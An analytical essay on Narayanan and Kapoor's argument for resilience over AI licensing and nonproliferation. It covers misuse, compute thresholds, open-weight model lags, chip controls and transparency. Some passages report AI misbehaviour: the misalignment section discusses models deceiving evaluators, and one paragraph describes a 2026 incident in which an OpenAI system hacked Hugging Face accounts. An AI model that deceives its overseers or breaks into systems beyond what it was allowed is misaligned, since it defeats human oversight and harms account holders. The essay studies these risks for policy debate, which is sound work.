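# Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience over licensing and nonproliferation in AI policy

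## What were Narayanan and Kapoor arguing against, and how do they see AI risk?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists at Princeton University who write about what AI can do and what governments should do about it. Narayanan is a professor and directs the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. Kapoor was a doctoral candidate there as of May 2026. They co-wrote the book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), about dubious and harmful uses of AI, and a newsletter of the same name. In 2025 they renamed the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, after their best-known essay.

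Since 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that governments should neither license the most capable AI models nor try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They favour resilience instead, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm, recover and adapt. They still hold this view. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan founded a research nonprofit called STABL in November 2026. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), written at the time of the founding, they called resilience the most neglected defence against AI risk and said it must become central.

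### The proposals of spring 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. Two months later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency license AI models above a certain level of capability. According to Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, safety fears have taken over the public conversation about AI at least once a year since the letter.

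Under licensing, a developer needs the government's permission to build or release certain models. Capability is hard to judge before a model exists, so OpenAI and others suggested a compute threshold, which would apply the rule to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Data centres could report any customer whose use passed a set level. Policymakers later settled on 10^26 arithmetic operations as the usual threshold, a figure that Narayanan and Kapoor consider arbitrary.

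They class licensing and similar measures as nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control. They use it for any policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, including export controls on chips and bans on open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Nobody can recall the copies, which is why open weights come up so often in this dispute.

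Narayanan and Kapoor keep a dated list of their main essays. With their 2023 post on licensing added, the texts that matter most for policy are these:

- June 2023: *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, which argues that governments could not enforce licences and that licences would concentrate the market.
- February 2024: *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a paper with Rishi Bommasani, Daniel E. Ho and Percy Liang on how to judge the dangers of open models.
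- March 2024: *AI safety is not a model property*, on why defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model.
- July 2024: *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.
- April 2025: *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University that sets out the whole worldview.
- May 2026: *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a reply to the writer Derek Thompson.

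By "normal", Narayanan and Kapoor mean that AI is like electricity and the internet, which transformed societies while people kept control of them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated their core claim that a long causal chain runs from a new capability to its effects on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. They present this as the median outcome, not a certainty. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) added that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by AI that improves itself.

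### Harm depends on context

Much of the policy advice starts from phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or plant malicious software. Suppose an attacker wants to get into a large company. He has a language model scan social media profiles and pick out employees who have posted personal details. The model then writes each of them a message about an urgent deadline on their current project and includes a link. When someone clicks it and types in a password, the attacker uses the password to log in to the account.

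Each request that a phishing attacker sends to a model looks ordinary on its own, because recruiters also scan profiles and marketers also write persuasive emails to named people. The malicious parts are the page behind the link and the attacker's own code, which connects the steps, and the model receives neither. Narayanan and Kapoor found in small tests of their own that models could write persuasive phishing emails from public information about the target. They concluded in *AI safety is not a model property* that the only way to make a model refuse such requests is to make it refuse to write emails.

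The last step of the attack, logging in with stolen passwords, fits this account badly because it is hard to mistake for marketing, but an attacker can do it without a model. Better training would not stop the attacker, because he needs no jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's training) and breaks no rule that the model could apply. A developer could try to supply the missing context by giving the model access to a user's personal data. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this breaks a basic rule of computer security, that each component should have only the access it needs, and creates a new way to steal the data. They conclude that the main protection has to come downstream of the model, in email filters and browser warnings.

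They extend the argument to biology. A would-be bioterrorist can find information on pathogens online, and the hard parts are getting materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. Most questions he would ask a model along the way are about synthetic biology in general. They write that only a model that refused all bioengineering requests would be certain not to help him. But a developer who only wants to make an attack less likely can block a much narrower set of questions.

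Narayanan and Kapoor do want refusals built into the model for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They originally listed non-consensual intimate images as well, but withdrew that example when a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the person depicted consented. Many developers block all nude images anyway, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this is worthwhile because legitimate users lose far less than they would if a model refused to write any emails. So the premise is partly a claim about how much legitimate users lose from blanket refusal, which varies with the kind of misuse. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, concluded that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way do not help.

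Narayanan and Kapoor concede much of this. They say that alignment training makes misuse harder for casual attackers, and that a company hosting its own model can review hundreds of queries from one account after the fact, which recovers much of the context that a single request lacks. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot do such a review. They judge whether that matters by marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and information make possible. In the February 2024 paper, they and their co-authors found that the marginal risk of open models was low for automated searches for software flaws and substantial for non-consensual intimate images.

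### A risk that may be zero

Misalignment means that an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user. Unlike phishing, it doesn't require a person with bad intent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss, and they define "speculative" precisely.

Early in 2025, astronomers put the chance that an asteroid called YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, so the true chance, without intervention, was 0% or 100%. The 2% reflected limited measurements, and more measurements settled the question. When an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, by contrast, most of the uncertainty comes from how events might unfold, and further observation is unlikely to remove it. Philosophers call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic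 and the second stochastic. On this definition, a risk is speculative when we do not know whether the true risk is zero and research could tell us.

Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk because the stories about it rest on assumptions that may be false. In the best-known story, an AI told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor respond with the example of a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ran red lights or stole, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. This answer doesn't address deception, since a system could behave well in tests and badly once it had power. They treat deception as an engineering problem. They acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but argue that developers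 can examine a model's internals and that better AI also makes deception easier to detect.

Calling a risk "speculative" in this sense doesn't indicate its size. YR4 was a speculative risk at 2%, and a 2% chance of an asteroid strike is not negligible. The comparison may also understate the danger of waiting. Further observations could show whether YR4 would hit Earth years ahead of the possible impact in 2032, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2024 that concrete evidence about AI risk may arrive too late.

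In July 2026 an OpenAI system hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* treats this as a textbook case of an AI pursuing goals in ways nobody intended. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, reported that the system reached four accounts and that researchers considered the attack noisy and stoppable. The assumption that AI systems can pick up such goals now looks more plausible than it did in 2025, but the attack adds little support for the further assumption that nobody could stop a system that did.

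### Numbers without a basis

A policymaker who is unsure whether a risk is real might still estimate its probability and weight the outcome accordingly. An outcome of value U with a 10% chance of happening counts as 0.1 × U, and the policymaker chooses the policy with the highest total of benefits minus costs. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such probabilities for AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

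Most risk estimates extrapolate from a reference class, a set of similar past events. A car insurer has thousands of earlier drivers to go on. Human extinction through AI has no such class. People have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither tells us whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The alternative is to deduce the probability from a precise model. For asteroids this works, because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones that nobody has seen. No comparable model exists for technological progress and governance. (YR4 is therefore an imperfect partner for misalignment. It shows the kind of uncertainty they mean, but the astronomers' 2% had solid physics behind it.)

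That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another about existential risks. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median among superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, was 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures very close to zero.

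Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why forecasters' track records cannot settle whose risk estimates to trust. Forecaster F always knows the true probability of an event. Forecaster G knows it too but never reports less than 1%, and so greatly overstates the rarest risks. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. For a floor of ε, the gap between their average scores shrinks in proportion to ε² under the logarithmic scoring rule and to ε³ under the Brier rule, which uses squared errors. Random variation in the scores hides a gap that small until the number of forecasts reaches the order of 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε⁶. With ε at 0.01, that means about a hundred million forecasts under the first rule and a trillion under the second, more than anyone will ever have.

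These objections are persuasive about precision, but they do less damage to the cost-benefit case, which does not need much precision. With eight billion people alive, the superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 30 million expected deaths and the AI experts' 3% to about 240 million, and either figure would justify a very large effort. To reject the calculation, Narayanan and Kapoor need the stronger claim that none of the estimates, including the low ones, has any basis. They do claim this, and they add that nobody knows whether restricting AI would lower or raise the risk. Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for such events are useful in general and can be useful for policy. The disagreement is limited, since Narayanan and Kapoor accept in principle that unique events can have probabilities and welcome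 forecasts of AI's measurable progress.

### What a state may restrict

Their remaining premise, which comes from political philosophy, is that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They argue that a rule forbidding a company to publish its model restricts both the company and everyone who would have used the model, so the government owes them a reason they could accept. Publicly funding defences against AI attacks does not restrict anyone's freedom to a comparable degree. Narayanan and Kapoor think the fight over California's AI safety bill in 2024 supports this argument. Some of the bill's opponents were companies protecting their interests, but in their experience many of the scholars who also opposed it felt that the government was overstepping its authority by acting on premises those scholars did not share.

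Besides this principle of justification, they propose one of robustness, under which governments should prefer policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

A reader commenting on the 2024 essay argued that declining to restrict AI is also a bet. The reader asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk if the forecasts are worthless. The reader also asked whether a good policy, if it has to help when the risk is negligible, should also have to help when the risk is high.

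The objection succeeds against the argument from probabilities, because throwing out the estimates removes the low ones along with the high ones and leaves the decision open. Narayanan and Kapoor do not say that governments should do nothing, but their belief that restriction would backfire needs other support, mainly from their arguments about enforcement and market concentration. The robustness principle also counts against part of their own programme. They admit in *AI as Normal Technology* that promoting open models would help if AI is normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They still recommend it, cautiously and with a readiness to change course. That readiness helps little once a model's weights are published, because nobody can unpublish them.

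Narayanan and Kapoor's case therefore has to rest mostly on the principle of justification, which places the burden of evidence on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a respectable position, but the victims of a misused model never agreed to its release, and they too could reasonably reject the developer's belief that it was safe. A rule about what the state may do to citizens does not settle how much risk citizens may impose on one another. By May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor were treating the principle as a matter of degree. They wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that precaution is sometimes warranted but needs a stronger justification than a response to demonstrated harm. The justification must be stronger still when a measure restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or when it bypasses normal lawmaking. They call measures with these features extraordinary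 interventions.

### Jobs adapt slowly, attackers do not

Their most familiar argument is that AI will change the economy over decades. Factories had electric power for nearly 40 years before the benefits appeared in productivity figures, because owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Readers have often taken this argument as a reason for calm about AI in general. Thompson, for one, accepted it for jobs but objected that it was not reassuring about cyberattacks or biological weapons.

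Narayanan and Kapoor replied in 2026 that they had never meant their argument from slow adoption, which is about the labour market, to cover misuse. An attacker has no workflows to redesign or regulator to satisfy, and can use a new capability as soon as he has it. For misuse, they rely on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on what society does to shift it. Slow adoption may even weaken their case here, because the defenders include schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor describe these as under-defended, and, as organisations, they adopt new tools slowly.

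## Why do they think licensing and nonproliferation would fail?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that keeping a new capability away from attackers would gain little time and do damage while it lasted, even if attackers could use the capability at once and hospitals needed years to adapt. In 2023 they argued against licences for developers. In 2025 they widened the argument to every policy that limits who can obtain powerful AI, and in 2026 they asked how strong a justification such policies need. Their argument about enforcement has hardly changed, but their estimate of the time restriction could gain has dropped from years to months, and they have become less opposed to export controls on chips.

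### Falling costs and wider surveillance

A licence binds only the developers who apply for one. Someone who means harm can train a model without applying, so the government has to find unlicensed training runs, most plausibly by monitoring data centres. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that this gets harder every year. As chips get cheaper and algorithms more efficient, training a model of any given ability takes less computation and looks more like ordinary business use. Inspectors then have to monitor smaller customers, in more data centres and more countries.

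Narayanan and Kapoor's example was Falcon, one of the most capable open-source language models of the time, which they estimated cost less than $1 million to train. Its developer used 384 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 60 days, or 552,960 chip-hours. Amazon rented out such chips for $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, which would put the cost between about $0.8 million and $2.3 million. Their estimate is right only if the hourly price was near the bottom of Amazon's range. They noted that bulk buyers usually pay less than the hourly rate.

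A million dollars was not enough to train a model like GPT-4, though. On a common scale, the research group Epoch AI scores Falcon at about 104 and the original GPT-4 at about 126. Epoch also estimates that OpenAI used nearly 90 times as much computation for GPT-4 as went into Falcon. At Falcon's rental prices and efficiency, that much computation would cost between $70 million and $200 million. The important question for a regulator in 2023 was how long such a cost would take to fall about a hundredfold, to a level that a small company could pay.

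Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to image recognition, where the computation needed to train a classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, about 1.7-fold a year, a hundredfold fall takes about eight and a half years. The fall seems to have been faster for language models. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which scores higher than GPT-4 on Epoch's scale and took less than a sixth of the computation to train. That implies a fall of nearly threefold a year, or a hundredfold in a little over four years, before counting cheaper chips. This is a rough estimate from one pair of models, and it may understate the rate of decline because V3 is the better model.

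A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective at the same pace. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used just under 10^25 operations for V4 Pro, released in April 2026, about a tenth of the usual threshold of 10^26. Even GPT-5 falls below the threshold, at 6.6 × 10^25, although Epoch labels that figure speculative. A government could keep lowering the threshold to cover the same level of ability, but it would then need the spreading surveillance that Narayanan and Kapoor predict. Raising the threshold along with the frontier would be much easier to enforce, but would leave last year's dangerous models unregulated.

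### What restriction would damage

In 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor's main worry about the effects of licensing was that only a handful of companies would be able to build the best models. When thousands of applications run on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit all of them. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compared this to the 2000s, when self-spreading programs called worms attacked computers running Microsoft Windows. Uniformity can also hurt job applicants, because someone rejected by a screening tool that every employer uses has nowhere else to apply. A few companies would also decide what chatbots may say, and could influence the opinions of everyone who talks to them.

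Narayanan and Kapoor also worried about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. They saw the 2023 lobbying for licences as an example, and expected licensed companies to dismiss critics as outsiders who did not understand the technology.

It is hard to tell how much licensing would add to monoculture, because markets also produce it by themselves. Windows became dominant without a licensing law, and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2023 that thousands of applications already depended on GPT-3.5. They do not estimate how much licensing would add. Regulatory capture is the more specific worry, since an agency that approves models needs expertise held mostly by the companies it supervises.

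By 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor were putting more weight on the argument that these policies are brittle. A policy that relies on one chokepoint fails everywhere as soon as somebody gets past it, for example by leaking a model's weights or learning to train an equivalent. Until then, it draws attention away from the places attacks would hit. It also limits safety research that needs deep access to a model to the few companies that have one. These arguments count against relying on restriction alone. A government that restricted models and also paid for better defences would lose much less when the restriction failed. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that restricting models tends to crowd out work on defences, which is a plausible guess about politics.

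The 2025 essay also describes nonproliferation as a mindset that places control as centrally as possible. A developer with this mindset might remove dual-use knowledge from a model, stop customers from training it further, or let it read a user's search history to judge the user's motives. Narayanan and Kapoor think such choices, with few exceptions, lead to systems with more autonomy and more access, and so raise the risk of losing control. Their claim fits the search history example well but fits the removal of knowledge poorly, because a model does not gain power by knowing less about pathogens.

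A licensing law could reduce competition and still fail to stop the developers it was written for, because a university laboratory would obey it or give up while a foreign laboratory would carry on as before. That outcome is dangerous only if someone outside the law's reach can train a powerful model. In 2023, well-funded companies abroad could do so, and criminals mostly could not. An early critic of the 2023 post objected that a rule can hardly be both unenforceable and stifling, since competition survives if developers ignore the rule and the rule works if they obey it. This assumes that all developers would respond the same way. The same critic complained that market concentration does not answer people who fear extinction. That is fair, and Narayanan and Kapoor answer those people with their view of the risk itself.

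### When is a restriction extraordinary?

By 2026 the dispute had moved from licences to government power in general. Thompson had written that AI's dangers called for extraordinary regulation, without saying exactly what he meant. In their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor judged such measures by three criteria: whether they are precautionary, whether they restrict people who are not responsible for the harm, and whether they bypass normal lawmaking. A measure can count as extraordinary without meeting all three, but each one it meets means it needs a stronger justification, as does the existence of a less restrictive remedy. A licensing law that Congress debated and passed would still be precautionary, and it would restrict companies and their ordinary customers more directly than it would restrict people who misuse models. Voluntary testing before release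 ranks low on these criteria, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it could do some good by giving defenders time to prepare.

They then compare AI with nuclear weapons. Keeping nuclear weapons in few hands has taken a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. These controls were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. Narayanan and Kapoor see no such physical bottleneck in AI, where the main techniques are public and rival states can catch up within months. They also note that governments had to build the nuclear regime only once. AI will not be the last powerful digital technology, so they fear that each new one would bring the same demands for control, and that governments would end up with permanent authority over what people may build and publish.

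They use encryption as an example of a technology whose restrictions later looked misguided. The US government limited exports of encryption software, proposed back doors so that it could read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released his code. Courts and the executive branch later undid these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that would at first have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet, but the version that passed covers only people who knowingly help a crime.

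These cases are a good argument against haste. They are a weaker guide to AI models that can act, because someone who reads bomb-making instructions still has to build the bomb, whereas an AI agent can carry out much of a cyberattack itself. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention a counterexample, in which Americans accepted a large expansion of federal surveillance after a wave of terrorism with dynamite.

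Finally, they argue that restrictions would escalate. To enforce nonproliferation seriously, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to models that companies host themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor ask people who favour extraordinary measures to say where they would stop.

### The case for control

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states should treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the recipient of each chip, inspectors would check that chips were where their owners said, and chips could switch themselves off if they crossed a forbidden border. They also propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. They do not try to keep AI from China, because they doubt that American companies could keep their secrets from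 a superpower without severely hampering their own work.

On licensing, these advocates of nonproliferation are close to Narayanan and Kapoor. They are also wary of licences for AI developers because, they write, good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They would rather make developers presumptively liable for part of the damage when somebody uses a model to cause a catastrophe, and have the government test safeguards.

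The main disagreement is over whom nonproliferation is meant to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor judge it by how soon a rival state or a rich laboratory catches up. Hendrycks and colleagues are thinking of terrorists, who do not train frontier models themselves. If nobody publishes a dangerous model, a terrorist group has to steal one or wait until it can afford to train its own, which could take years at the rates worked out above.

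Hendrycks and colleagues also deny that wide access helps defenders as much as attackers. A browser like Chrome gets frequent updates, but the software that runs a power grid may go unpatched for years, and an engineered pathogen can spread faster than anyone develops a cure. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open release who makes the same point about hospitals, which cannot change their defences in a week, while a ransomware crew can change its tactics that quickly. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that automated searches for software flaws tend to favour defenders, so restricting them would backfire. That can be true of software that is updated often, even if the critics are right about software that is rarely patched.

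Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) is the most careful treatment of licensing itself. It examines approval regulation, in which a company must test its product and a regulator can then refuse to let it go further, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. This works for drugs because a drug is a single identifiable molecule, trials are hard to hide, and regulators know to look for harms such as liver damage. It suits AI badly because customers can alter a model by training it further, and it is unclear when the result becomes a new product. There is also no agreed list of harms to test for. Unlike a drug that fails its trials, an unreleased model can still cause harm if someone steals it, so a regulator might have to approve training as well as release.

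Carpenter and Ezell are more hopeful about enforcement than Narayanan and Kapoor. The largest training runs use so much computing power that data-centre operators could notice them, and if costs keep rising, a regulator will have only a few companies to watch. Approval regulation may even depend on an industry having few firms, in which case the concentration that Narayanan and Kapoor consider a drawback of licensing would also make it enforceable. Both sides have a point about costs, because the cost of training the best model has been rising while the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls. A licence could therefore be enforceable for the most advanced models but not for those a year or two behind.

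Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for licensing AI may not yet exist, mainly because the rules would be hard to enforce and the risks are poorly defined. They think regulators could learn over time, as they did with American drug law, which began in 1906 with powers over medicines already on sale, added review before sale in the 1930s, and required proof of effectiveness only in 1962. But they admit that gradual learning is a poor plan if the worst harm comes early.

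### How much time would restriction buy?

In 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that licensing the most powerful models would gain "a few years" at most. In 2026 they put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months, and took this as the most time that nonproliferation could gain. The two figures measure different things. The 2023 figure was a guess at how long training would stay too expensive for most developers. The 2026 figure is the gap while companies are free to publish their models' weights, and a ban on publishing them would presumably lengthen it.

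Several groups have measured that gap. Epoch AI averages it day by day across many public tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) included tests that developers have never seen. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimate the gap for hacking alone. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public and private tests.

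| Source | What it covers | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter criterion |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 tests | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

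Private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Epoch warns that its figure may be too low for this reason, and because the leading companies do not release all of their best models. The true lag may therefore be closer to eight months than to four, which is longer than "a few months" suggests but well short of years.

The gap on the hardest tasks can also be much wider than an average suggests. In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered a model that the Chinese company Moonshot was about to publish. Given 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so with about 20. Yet Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did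 not stop it from trying. By October, Epoch had found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor listed export controls on hardware among the nonproliferation policies they considered infeasible to enforce. But a year later they called the American controls on chips "a modest intervention", since countries often restrict sensitive exports to protect a technological lead. They added that such controls do much less to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

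There does seem to be a physical bottleneck at the frontier. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that even a hundredfold rise in Huawei's chip production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's output. One constraint is the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times the usable memory it gets at home in 2028, it would still produce only about a ninth as much as Nvidia.

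Chinese laboratories have got round the shortage partly by renting American chips in other countries and partly by distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes how the US government and American AI companies clamped down on such tactics in November 2026. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that the clampdown was already delaying Z.ai's next flagship model. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said the company expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad.

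Chip controls affect misuse as well as national rivalry, because the open-weight models that lead these tests all come from Chinese companies. If every laboratory released a model every twelve months instead of every six, and each new model still arrived as close to the frontier as before, the best open model would be about three months further behind on average and six months further behind just before each release. The lag would grow more if the new models were also weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that restriction delays access by months, but how many months depends partly on policy, and chip controls do more against misuse than the two acknowledge.

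Chip controls cannot take away a level of ability that China has already reached. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. Even at a third of that speed, the site could in principle repeat the whole training run for DeepSeek's V4 Pro in under a week.

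## What do they want governments to do instead?

Narayanan and Kapoor took their idea of resilience from two legal scholars, Marchant and Stevens (2017), who define it in *Resilience* as the capacity of a system to deal with harm. Their example is an electricity company in a storm. The company is resilient if few homes lose power and it quickly reconnects those that do. It has to prepare before the storm, but the preparations help only once something has gone wrong.

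Marchant and Stevens compare resilience with three older ways of governing a new technology. In risk analysis, regulators estimate the dangers from existing data and reduce them to an acceptable level. Under precaution, they hold the technology back until someone has shown that it is safe. Liability makes whoever caused a harm pay for it afterwards. Most technologies need a mixture, but the two scholars give an example of where each approach should lead:

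| Approach | When it takes effect | Permissive or prohibitive | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Before harm | Permissive | A new chemical |
| Precaution | Before harm | Prohibitive | Genetic modification of a flu virus |
| Liability | After harm | Prohibitive | A self-driving car accident |
| Resilience | After harm | Permissive | Artificial intelligence |

Narayanan and Kapoor think risk analysis and precaution are poorly suited to AI because its risks are hard to establish before people use it. They consider liability better, but note that it is often unclear what caused a harm and that fear of lawsuits can hold back useful products.

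The reasons Marchant and Stevens gave in 2017 for choosing resilience for AI are less convincing now. They chose it partly because they thought the danger from superintelligence was "diffuse and distant", and they suggested kill switches in case a harmful system appeared. A kill switch would do little to stop an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. They also wrote that the case for precaution is much stronger when the likely risks are serious and irreversible, and people who fear an AI catastrophe describe the risks that way.

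Narayanan and Kapoor also define resilience more broadly than Marchant and Stevens, who mean limiting the damage after a harm. They include measures that stop a shock from doing any harm. The shock might be the theft of a model's weights, or a new model that suddenly makes some kind of attack easier. An email filter that blocked every phishing message would count as resilience under their definition. This breadth makes the idea more attractive, but it also means that much of their programme is ordinary prevention, applied to the targets of attacks rather than to AI developers.

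### Four groups of measures

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor sort their proposals into four groups:

- **Protecting democratic society.** Governments should support the institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- **Building the capacity to respond.** This includes money for research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, technical experts in government, international cooperation and public education about AI.
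- **Preparing for particular harms.** Examples are early-warning systems, defences against known threats, incentives for defenders to use AI, reporting of adverse events, and legal protection for outside researchers and whistleblowers.
- **Spreading AI and control over it.** Governments should promote competition, including through open model releases, make AI widely available for defence, and have several regulators, ideally competing with one another, instead of one in charge of everything.

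Narayanan and Kapoor call all but the last group "no regret" policies, meaning they should help no matter how AI turns out. They acknowledge that the last group could make a superintelligent system harder to control, presumably because no single authority could stop everyone who had one.

The distinction between the groups is less clear than this suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor count encouraging defenders to use AI as a "no regret" policy, but not making AI widely available for defence. Someone who expects superintelligence soon might regret both. For example, a hospital that lets an AI agent repair its network gives the agent the kind of access that a misaligned system could abuse.

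### Finding out what AI does

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in itself. In *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports* (June 2023), they complained that nobody knew how many people used chatbots to diagnose an illness or how often the answers were wrong. They asked AI companies to report regularly on harmful content, as social media platforms do. Each company would define each kind of harm and report how often it occurred, what the company had done about it, and how well that had worked. The reports would cover users who trust a wrong answer and offensive content nobody requested, as well as deliberate misuse.

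A company could produce such figures by having AI sort a small sample of conversations and people judge the difficult ones. For open models, the duty would fall on the cloud services that host them, so determined criminals could avoid being counted by running a model at home.

Companies still disclose little of this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 of them on 100 items, from the sources of their training data to the effects of their models. Kapoor was one of the lead authors, and Narayanan sits on the advisory board. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and only slightly above 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

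Transparency scores have fallen since 2024 partly because the team rewrote the items and raised the standard for several of them. Companies were also less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

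The transparency scores also complicate the case for open models. IBM and AI21 Labs publish weights and are fairly transparent, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30. Outsiders can test a model if its weights are published, but the weights don't show what went into it or how people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise a similar trade-off in their 2025 essay, writing that open models help research on risks but closed models may be easier to monitor.

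In July 2025, Narayanan and 19 other researchers proposed several ways policy could produce better evidence. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release and to make large AI companies disclose their safety practices to the public as well as to officials. They also proposed a safe harbour to protect outside researchers who follow agreed rules and disclose problems responsibly. To measure how easily someone could misuse a model, researchers often have to jailbreak it, which violates the company's terms of service and can lead to a ban or legal action.

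Adverse-event reporting would collect cases of actual harm after AI systems are released. The researchers modeled it on the US government's database of cyber incidents, though nobody has yet settled what counts as an adverse event for AI or who must report it. The existing AI Incident Database relies on news stories, so it reflects what journalists choose to cover, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out. Whistleblower protection would help when employees know of a danger that their company has left out of its reports.

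According to Tech Policy Press' *Transparency Won't Be Enough for AI Accountability*, disclosure laws often achieve little unless a funded agency arranges independent audits and can impose serious fines. A transparency programme therefore needs some of the same expertise and authority as a licensing agency, although its mistakes would do developers much less harm.

### Can gathering evidence become an excuse?

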